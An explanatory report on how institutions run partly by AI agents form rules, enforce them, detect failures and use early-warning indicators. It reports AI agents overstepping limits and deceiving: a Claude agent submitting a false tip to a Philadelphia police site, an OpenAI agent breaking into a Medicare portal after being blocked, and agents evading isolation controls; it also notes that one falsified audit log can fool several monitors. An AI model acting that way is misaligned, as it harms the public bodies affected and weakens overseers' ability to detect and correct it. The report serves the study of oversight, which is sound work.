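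Tests on single agents wouldn't have predicted which letter the population settled on. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory, choosing between Q and M, picked M 50.8% of the time, which could be chance. An agent that had matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed to match almost always switched. But agents that had done both leaned towards M, and by the third interaction they chose it about 56% of the time. Each choice of M made the next one more likely, so the population usually settled on M.

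Ashery and colleagues then measured the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that could overturn an established convention. It ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% (16 agents out of 24), depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In a similar experiment on people, the threshold was about 25%.

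The models are old and the choice of letter was trivial, so these percentages don't carry over to a working institution. The difference between the two letters may matter more. A written rule could need constant enforcement if it goes against what agents drift towards, and might need very little if it matches. An operator can check this by starting a test population on the written rule, letting it run without intervention, and then adding committed agents a few at a time.

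### Agents that make their own laws

Ostrom's third principle is that users should be able to help change the rules. Research on whether AI agents can govern a shared resource began with *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a fishery and must avoid exhausting it. The paper reports that even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs, and that communication between agents was key to success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a sentence added to the prompt to help agents that fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. The sentence states how much would be too much if every agent took that amount. Later versions of the simulation added elected leaders, reputation and penalties, but the experimenters still chose or limited the institution.

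Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write their own laws as short programs. After each round of fishing, they could propose laws, preview each law's effects and vote. Once a law passed, the software enforced it in every later round, so enforcement did not depend on the agents. Each agent needed seven fish a round, or 35 for all five. The lake could supply 50 a round in the easiest setting but only 28, enough for four agents, in the hardest.

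Rehm counted a run as a success if the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. In the easy setting, law-making raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, though after correcting for the number of comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. In the hard setting, success rose from 0% to 2.5%. Reliable enforcement didn't help much there, because the agents rarely passed laws that would have saved them. They often proposed to remove a member, but passed only 1.6% of such laws when the preview named the victim. Giving the community a reserve of 100 units raised success in the hard setting to 27.5%, mostly without any removals.

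Rehm then put one removal law to repeated votes and changed only when it took effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal came later and the preview showed no effect. A gap remained even when voters were given the full text of the law, though most of them described the removal in their own words. An institution whose agents vote on rules should therefore record what the voters saw as well as what the rule does.

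### Whether good rules make the agents' character unimportant

If enforcement can restrain agents that ignore a written ban, safety may not need to depend on what the agents want. A theoretical companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, proposes to base safety on incentives and penalties that make compliance the agents' best choice, whatever goals they acquired in training. But it also calls existing training methods "crucial", so it doesn't treat the agents' character as irrelevant.

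Marsden and colleagues tested part of the idea in their simulated settlement by keeping the rules fixed and changing the agents' minds. They disabled parts of the original agents, reset them in the middle of tasks, fed them lies and replaced them all with a language model. A central ledger checked every attempted action against the actual state of the world. Five properties held throughout:

- there was only one official history;
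- the ledger refused every invalid action and gave a reason;
- a new or reset agent could recover its duties from the record;
- the ledger never accepted the same work twice;
- it never accepted a false claim that work was complete.

Performance, however, depended heavily on the agents. One lie caused about 900 useless actions per run among agents that trusted its source, and none among agents that distrusted the source. The ledger rejected all the invalid attempts, but it couldn't make the agents productive.

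Even the five guarantees have passed only an easy test, because no agent looked for a way around the ledger. At OpenAI, agents looked for ways around the controls meant to isolate them, and found some. Other experiments also had different results under identical rules. In Rehm's easy setting, law-making helped with five of the eight models and harmed one. With a single added sentence, agents could go from accepting their own removal 2.5% of the time to accepting it 91% of the time. In Ashery and colleagues' game, some populations kept a convention that others dropped immediately.

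The claim therefore holds only for properties that a system can check at a point every action must pass through, and only while agents can't bypass that point. A ledger can establish whether a delivery arrived but not whether a referee read a paper carefully, so a journal still depends on having conscientious referees.

### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg draws on Ostrom, the philosophy of science and research on organisations to propose seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents. The examples concern a scientific journal, and the last column gives the risks or open questions Törnberg raises for each principle.

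| Principle | Example at a journal | Risk or open question |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute in return for benefits | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews, or operators who trade favours |
| Authority that others can challenge | Editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal to someone independent | Editors may conform in order to score well |
| Separate functions | One process judges whether a paper is sound, another how much attention it deserves | Whether the two stay coordinated |
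| Independent viewpoints | Referees come from different operators and model families, and judge before seeing each other's views | When sharing information helps more than it harms |
| Criticism and correction | Agents gain credit for replications and for well-founded challenges | Floods of pointless or tactical challenges |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods | Agents may pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
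| Learning and adaptation | The journal tries out different rules and revises them | Rules that work separately may clash when combined |

The first principle resembles Ostrom's condition that benefits should match contributions, which was well supported in Cox and colleagues' review. The fourth has no counterpart among Ostrom's conditions, because fishers don't run on a shared model that could make them all misjudge the fish stock.

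Törnberg warns against assuming that principles from human institutions will work for agents, and treats all seven as hypotheses to test on matched populations. Agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways, and experiments on people offer little guidance about agents, because an operator can copy an agent after it succeeds and delete it after it is penalised.

Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal for AI researchers that puts several of the principles into practice. It holds lasting operators responsible for their agents, publishes its rules in machine-readable form, and keeps a public log of its decisions. Outsiders could use the rules and the log to calculate the gap between its written and actual procedure. Törnberg presents the journal as an illustration and reports no results from it.

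## Whether people can still notice and correct failures

A public log of decisions, like the one MoltJournal keeps, protects a journal only if somebody reads it in time and has the authority to reverse a bad decision. Sociologists and engineers have studied for decades why capable organisations fail at this. Most of their cases predate AI agents, but the reasons they found apply fairly well to organisations that use them.

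### Why organisations miss their own failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can usually fix a problem in one department before it affects another. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, where several small faults combined and operators misread the state of the reactor.

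In a complex system, people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise. If the system is also tightly coupled, there is no time to improvise, so they need a fixed drill imposed from the centre. Perrow thought that no organisation could meet both needs well.

AI agents can push an ordinary office towards this combination. Suppose a claims agent relies on addresses that another firm's agent updates, and payments leave the bank within ten seconds. The shared addresses add complexity, and the instant payments tighten the coupling. An auditor can measure coupling as the time between a mistake and the moment it becomes irreversible. If staff check payments only once a day, ten seconds is too short for them to stop a mistaken one. Holding each payment for a day would loosen the coupling without any change to the agents. Complexity is harder to measure, but a rough indicator is the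 share of past incidents that developed in a way that the organisation's list of risks did not include.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin thought Perrow was too pessimistic. From the 1980s, they and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where accidents seemed rarer than Perrow's theory implied. They called these high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews trained constantly and checked each other's work. They normally followed strict routines, but in an emergency whoever knew most took charge, whatever their rank. This is close to the mixture of strict routine and individual discretion that Perrow considered impossible.

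The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). American nuclear weapons had never detonated by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability view, but Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm at other bases. Faulty wiring at one of them, in Wisconsin, set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off.

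An accident-free record can't settle the dispute between Perrow's theory and high-reliability research. The theory doesn't predict when the inevitable accident will happen, and high-reliability researchers can always reply that an organisation that had one wasn't highly reliable. Near misses, and what staff did about them, are more informative. Aircraft carrier crews had years to learn how their equipment fails, but staff have far less time if an operator replaces the model behind a thousand agents every few months.

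Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, explained how people can see a warning repeatedly without acting on it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. When some boosters came back with damaged rings, engineers investigated, decided the remaining safety margin was large enough and accepted that amount of damage as normal. They then judged worse damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to break a rule, because each decision went through the proper procedure. This differs from institutional drift because people change the standard itself, rather than keeping a rule fixed while outside conditions change.

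A claims team might set a limit of 1% on its agents' errors, see 1.5% without any disaster, and then treat 1.5% as the limit. If the limit kept rising this way, comparing each quarter with the last would show only small changes. The team should therefore keep the original limit on the chart and count how often anyone raises or waives it. Some increases will be reasonable, since the original figure may have been a guess, so the team should also record the evidence for each one.

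The engineer David Woods studies what happens when demand exceeds everything an organisation planned for. A brittle organisation works well up to its limit and then fails abruptly. Woods calls the opposite quality, the capacity to stretch, graceful extensibility. A hospital that runs out of emergency beds might call in off-duty nurses, postpone routine operations and send some patients elsewhere. These measures take time to arrange, so Woods stresses noticing early that spare capacity is running out and having neighbours who will help. An organisation can measure how much capacity a team has left when it first asks for help, and how long the help takes to arrive.

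### How a small rise in workload can swamp reviewers

Suppose that agents at a public office make 400 decisions an hour and refer 10% of them to a review desk. The desk can handle 50 cases an hour, so it is busy 80% of the time. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random. If u is the share of time the desk is busy, it has u/(1−u) cases on average, including the one under review. This number also equals arrivals per hour multiplied by the average time each case spends there. Since u is arrivals divided by capacity, the average time simplifies to

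1/(capacity − arrivals).

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Average cases at the desk | Average time from referral to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 45 | 90% | 9 | 12 minutes |
| 48 | 96% | 24 | 30 minutes |
| 49 | 98% | 49 | 60 minutes |

If an update made the agents refer 12% of decisions instead of 10%, the number of cases reaching the desk would rise from 40 to 48, and the average case would take five times as long. At 13%, cases would arrive faster than the desk could handle them, and the backlog would keep growing. A real office has several reviewers and can put urgent cases first, so its figures will differ, but delays still rise steeply near full capacity.

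Reviewers may hide the strain by working faster. At 50 cases an hour, each review takes 72 seconds on average. Cutting this to 62 seconds raises capacity to 58 cases an hour. If 48 cases arrive each hour, the average delay returns to six minutes, but reviewers spend 14% less time on each case. An office that reports its delays should therefore also report how many errors its reviewers catch.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

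Something similar happened in 2026 at arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each paper briefly. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts their number at 150 to 300.

| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
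| September 2025 | 26,646 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, first month of the cap | 42,152 |

The 2025 figure comes from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* and the October 2026 figure from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The rest come from arXiv's announcement of the cap, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by 30% in the year to September 2025 and by 51% in the following year. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

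Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and arXiv's moderators dealt individually with the few who far exceeded it. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026, in 404 Media). arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in the previous year. It stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, and announced one-year bans for submitting AI slop.

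The record in October doesn't prove that the cap failed, because submissions usually rise in autumn. According to arXiv's statistics, they rose by about 18% between September and October 2024. The 4% rise in 2026 might mean that the cap held back growth, but a single earlier year is a weak basis for comparison.

The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of the moderators' workload. Xataka cites an example from the late Ralph Wijers, one of arXiv's editorial leaders, of a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty. A moderator can reject that at a glance, but a dense and plausible paper takes much longer. The cap might therefore save many hours by stopping a few people from sending dozens of dense papers, even if more people submit one each. Co-authors may get around the cap by taking turns to submit. The time from submission to posting and the hours moderators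 spend on each paper would be better measures of whether the cap works.

Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. In Woods's terms, arXiv reduced demand because it couldn't extend its capacity fast enough. The cap also restricts careful authors who have three good papers ready in the same month.

Readers catch errors that moderators don't look for, but they are also short of time. According to RMF24, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that going through all the new papers every day had become impossible without AI tools to pick out the most valuable. If these tools share a base model with the agents that wrote the papers, both may miss the same mistakes.

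### Five measures of correction

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Share of deliberately inserted wrong decisions that reviewers correct | Reviewers may recognise the planted cases |
| Time to detect | Time from a failure until someone responsible for the agent recognises it | Leaves out failures that nobody has found |
| Time to report | Time from recognition until someone at the affected institution who can act knows about it | Looks too short if it ends when somebody sends a message |
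| Reversals on appeal | Share of appealed decisions that the institution overturns | Most people may never appeal |
| Success without the agents | Share of essential cases that staff complete correctly with the agents switched off | Staff may prepare for an announced test |

An organisation's average time to detect failures can rise because it starts looking harder. Suppose an office finds three failures after one, two and three days, while two others go unnoticed. Its average is two days. If a thorough audit then finds the other two after 100 days, the average rises to about 41 days, although the office is now better at finding failures.

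The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many decisions were wrong. The research organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US federal health programme for older people. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and the plans fully or partly overturned about 82% of those, or roughly 10% of all refusals. Even if the plans decided every appeal correctly, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 10% to 98%, because nobody reconsidered the rest. Checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would narrow the range.

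Staff may also lose the skills they would need to work without the agents. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

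A public office could test whether its staff can still notice and correct failures by switching off its agents for one unannounced morning each quarter. It would have to decide beforehand which cases are essential, because its staff couldn't do all of the agents' work.

### What a low override rate means

Many organisations track the override rate, the share of an agent's decisions that human reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the agent's decisions are good or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

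| | Good agents, attentive reviewers | Poor agents, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the agents get wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Share of those errors that reviewers catch | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions that get through | 0% | 18% |

The table assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision. Planting errors lets an observer tell the two offices apart, as with recorded violations.

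Reviewers may miss an AI system's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

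People trained in AI still seem to miss its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed AI training. Half received sound advice from a language model, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice, but those given sound advice scored an average of 85% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73% for those given flawed advice.

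People can also trust machines too little. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. An institution can't assume that its reviewers trust AI too much or too little, so it has to test them.

As agents make fewer errors, reviewers may become worse at finding those that remain. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planting errors in agents' work to test reviewers makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. But reviewers then probably catch a larger share of errors during the test than they would without it.

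Reviewers could also record their own decision on a random sample of cases before they see the agent's. This takes longer, but the agent can't influence their answers. If reviewers often disagree with the agent on these cases but rarely override it in normal review, that would be a strong sign of automation bias.

### Two incidents and their delays

In the summer of 2026, agents from two AI developers acted on public bodies' websites in ways the developers had not intended. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in,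 entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some of the information it wanted. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

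The Philadelphia dates below come from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

| Interval | Philadelphia tip | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| From the event until the developer found it | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | At most 54 days (19 June to 12 August) |
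| From then until the developer told the public body | 9 days (to 7 October) | At least 29 days (to 10 September) |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

These are local dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days for the Medicare breach because it counts from 18 June, the American date.

The total delays are almost the same, but Anthropic took longer to find its incident and OpenAI took longer to report one it knew about. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The total alone would hide this difference, which matters because Anthropic needed better monitoring and OpenAI needed a deadline for telling others.

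The Medicare report took at least 38 days, rather than 29, if measured until the prime minister's office learned of the breach. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Neither the Philadelphia police nor the Australian government noticed the AI agents' actions on its own. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that police learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in their records, marked as spam. The spam marking kept the tip from investigators but didn't alert anyone that an AI agent was sending false information. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas,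 2026) reports that the Australian inquiry would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

How long a failure goes undetected depends heavily on when somebody decides to look for it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of old records that it started after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, another case began in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If a company searches its logs every 90 days and failures happen at random times, it will take an average of 45 days to find each one, even if the searches miss nothing.

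### The argument that institutions could stop serving people

In both incidents, people still had the power to investigate and demand changes once they knew. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose this power even without any rogue agent or sudden jump in AI capabilities. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
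2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a loss of influence in one can spread to the rest.
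6. If people lose enough influence everywhere, they can no longer command resources or change outcomes, perhaps permanently.

A critic could object that institutions have often served a few people at the expense of the rest. Kulveit and colleagues concede that history includes abhorrent outcomes. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that institutions serve people better than they would if they could function without people.

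Even so, an institution can depend on people's work and still treat them badly. Slave plantations depended entirely on the labour of people they brutalised. And rich countries support many pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, although most of them can vote and many have working relatives.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less and may listen to them less. Political scientists disagree about how widely this pattern holds. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to produce authoritarian rule, while Andersen and Ross (2014) found that oil has hindered transitions to democracy since the 1970s. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on citizens therefore looks like one of several supports for good government,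 and losing it would be dangerous mainly where the others are weak.

The claim that AI will weaken people's influence depends on AI mostly replacing them. It might instead help citizens understand a bill, compare suppliers or write an appeal, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Labour's share of American national income has also stayed near 60% for over a century despite extensive automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the thinking to people, while AI can do both. If AI keeps improving across most kinds of work, the historical record will be a poor guide to its effects.

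AI may also respond to good incentives more effectively, and people can change the incentives. In the simulated market in *Institutional AI*, fines and suspensions reduced collusion, but a written ban did not. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about cases where the government is the problem. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its people. Developers could also train an AI agent to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened official would, but whoever controls the agent might retrain it to obey them.

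Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state corrects a failing economy, it may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. This shows how people could lose influence, but not that losses will outweigh corrections. Failure in one area sometimes prompts action in another. Information Age reports that the Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

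The final step is the most speculative. A gradual process leaves time to respond, and Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open research question at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But institutions that stopped working for people might also get worse at building power stations and chip factories, which would slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that an economy can grow and public services can improve while people lose influence, so nobody may see a reason to respond until it is too late. That concern is plausible enough to justify measuring people's influence separately from how well they live.

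### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including the first four in this table, but acknowledge having no outside standard to compare them with.

| Measure | Why it might matter | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Shows how far the economy depends on people's work | People can have influence without working |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Shows how much money moves without a human decision | Supervision may be a formality |
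| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Shows who makes the choices that shape a firm | Firms may disagree about what "mainly" means |
| Complexity of legislation | Shows whether people can follow the law without help | Laws were complicated before AI |
| How often policy changes after public opinion does | Tests influence more directly | Both may respond to the same event |

Responsiveness to public opinion is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues care about, but researchers disagree about its level even without AI agents. Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 American policy questions and, after accounting for the views of rich people and interest groups, found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Branham and colleagues (2017) replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about 90% of such questions, so the middle class usually gets what it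 wants anyway. A change in responsiveness, measured the same way over time, would therefore be better evidence than its level.

A single institution can more easily test how much influence people have over it, by recording what happens when they object. Suppose a benefits office sends a random sample of complaints to an independent panel every year. Before the office introduced AI agents, it changed its decision in 80% of the cases where the panel found the complaint justified. If it now does so in only 30%, the people it serves have lost influence. The number of complaints might not reveal this, because people who expect no answer may stop complaining.

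### Public trust and justified authority

Public trust is the belief that an institution is competent and honest, and surveys can measure it. Justified authority means the institution has good grounds for making decisions that bind people. Writers often call both "legitimacy", which makes it easy to treat a good survey result as proof that an institution deserves its power.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies authority. Some point to consent or a fair democratic procedure. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by using their own judgement. A tax office run by AI agents might meet Raz's condition by calculating everyone's tax correctly, but still lack legitimate authority on a democratic view if no elected official could change its rules.

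Trust still matters because it affects whether people cooperate. In surveys of Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people were more willing to obey when they thought the authorities had treated them fairly. But an institution that seems fair can gain trust without deserving it. Suppose one benefits office uses a patient, courteous AI agent to explain its refusals, but 10% of them are wrong and nobody can appeal. Another office is brusque, but only 2% of its refusals are wrong and it corrects those quickly. The courteous office might well score higher in a survey of trust.

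An institution should therefore report trust separately from its error rate, legal mandate and appeal outcomes. It can also test whether people's trust depends on how well it performs. The courteous office could truthfully tell a random half of its applicants that one refusal in ten is wrong, then ask all of them how much they trust it. If the two groups' answers barely differ, the trust score is little help in detecting when the office's decisions are getting worse.

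## How well indicators predict, and how they can mislead

A trust score that stays high while an office's decisions get worse gives no warning of trouble. Other indicators can fail in the same way, so anyone who proposes one as an early warning needs grounds for expecting it to work. The case for early-warning indicators rests on four premises:

1. Something measurable changes before an institution fails.
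2. An observer can see the change early enough to respond.
3. The measurement keeps its meaning once people start acting on it.
4. Somebody has the power to prevent the failure or limit the damage.

An indicator can warn of a failure only if something measurable changes beforehand, and the evidence that this happens is mixed. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances before they collapse, but this slowing did not appear before the major stock market crashes, and a bad update to a shared model may come with no visible change beforehand. The longest records of successful prediction come from politics and banking, where researchers have decades of failures to study.

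### Forecasting political crises

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, tried to predict two years ahead which countries would have a political crisis. They counted civil wars, genocides, and sudden collapses of democracy or central authority as crises. They found 141 crises between 1955 and 2003. A crisis began in only 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

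Because crises are rare, the study used a method that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. It matched each of the 117 crises with usable data to three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time, then compared the two groups two years before the crisis. It tested many variables but needed only four: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of a crisis were over 30 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions than in full autocracies.

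In the matched samples, the model correctly classified about 80% of the crises and 82% of the stable cases. Goldstone and colleagues then tested it on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the model using only earlier data, ranked the countries by risk, and flagged the top fifth.

| | Crisis two years later | No crisis two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
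| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 crises (86%), but only 18 of its 251 flags (7%) were right. About 59% of flags were right in the matched samples, because the researchers had made crises far more common there than they are in the world. The flags were still informative, since a flagged country was about 24 times as likely to have a crisis as an unflagged one. Some of the false alarms may also have been early warnings, since Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the top tenth of risk have a crisis within five years.

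This test was only partly independent. The team had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, so most of the 21 crises had already influenced the model. The model flagged three of the four crises that were new to the data, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on later years. The model's accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade used in the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in forecasts of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If an institution replaces the AI model behind its agents every few months, its indicators could lose accuracy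 much sooner.

A flawed forecast can still be better than relying on expert judgement. The United States Institute of Peace notes that governments relied on experts for most of the period after the Second World War, and that the experts failed to predict major events adequately.

### Predicting banking crises

Banks often get into trouble after a long lending boom. The credit-to-GDP gap measures the size of the boom as the ratio of credit to GDP minus the long-term trend of that ratio. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Under Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, regulators use the gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. Regulators can then let banks use that capital to absorb losses in bad times.

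*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) compared the credit-to-GDP gap with five other indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012: growth in credit, growth in GDP, growth in house prices, the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments, and a measure of how far banks rely on wholesale and foreign funding. It scored each indicator by its AUC, the measure used earlier for the beehives. Two to five years before a crisis, the credit-to-GDP gap was the best single indicator. Closer to the crisis, the debt-payment share did better.

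Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe first identified the credit-to-GDP gap as a warning sign in 2002, and later studies confirmed its value on new data that included the 2008 crisis. A single crisis that hits many countries at once is weaker evidence than separate crises in those countries, but *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) found that 2008 did not dominate its results from 15 countries over almost 150 years.

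The credit gap's accuracy depends heavily on how analysts calculate the trend. The standard method has a smoothing parameter, and a higher value makes the trend straighter. Kauko and Tölö found that the best value was much lower than the standard 400,000, but *Measuring the Credit Gap* reports that the indicator performs far worse at 1,600, the usual value for quarterly data. Researchers who tune such a setting on past crises can easily overestimate how well the indicator will predict the next one. Giese, Andersen and colleagues found that the gap had given advance warning of past banking distress in the UK, but cautioned that it might not do so in future and suggested other indicators to use alongside it. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, found useful information in household and cross-border debt, especially in combination with property prices.

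Drehmann and Tsatsaronis think regulators should consider the credit-to-GDP gap in their decisions but not follow it automatically. They say an indicator should be accurate and should signal a crisis early enough for a response to take effect, which the Basel guidance puts at two to three years or more beforehand. The signal also shouldn't switch on and off repeatedly, and policymakers should be able to understand it. Policymakers may still find it hard to act on the gap because it sometimes stays high during a recession, when requiring banks to hold more capital could meet strong political resistance.

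### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 marketplaces, of which 20 (2%) will fail in the next year. Its indicator raises an alarm for 80% of those 20 and for 10% of the other 980, which gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Only about 14% of the alarms (16 of 114) are correct.

In general, if p is the chance of failure, d the share of failures detected and f the share of sound institutions that set off an alarm, the share of alarms that are right is

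p·d / [p·d + (1−p)·f].

The table keeps d at 80% and f at 10% and changes only p.

| Chance of failure | Share of alarms that are right | Chance of failure when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 73% | 6.9% |

A report that an indicator is "80% accurate" is almost meaningless without knowing how often failures occur, measured over the interval between readings. Suppose an exchange reads an indicator every minute of a 390-minute trading day. A false-alarm rate of 10% would produce about 39 false alarms a day. To have only one a week, the exchange would need to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.05%.

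Requiring two indicators to agree can make alarms much more reliable. If two indicators like the regulator's make independent errors, they will raise a joint alarm for 64% of failing marketplaces and 1% of sound ones. With a 2% chance of failure, a joint alarm is right about 57% of the time, though the regulator misses more failures than with one indicator. But the errors may not be independent. Nagaraj and Lee describe a "monitoring monoculture" in which several monitors all read the same audit log, so falsifying that log misleads all of them.

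### Where to set the threshold

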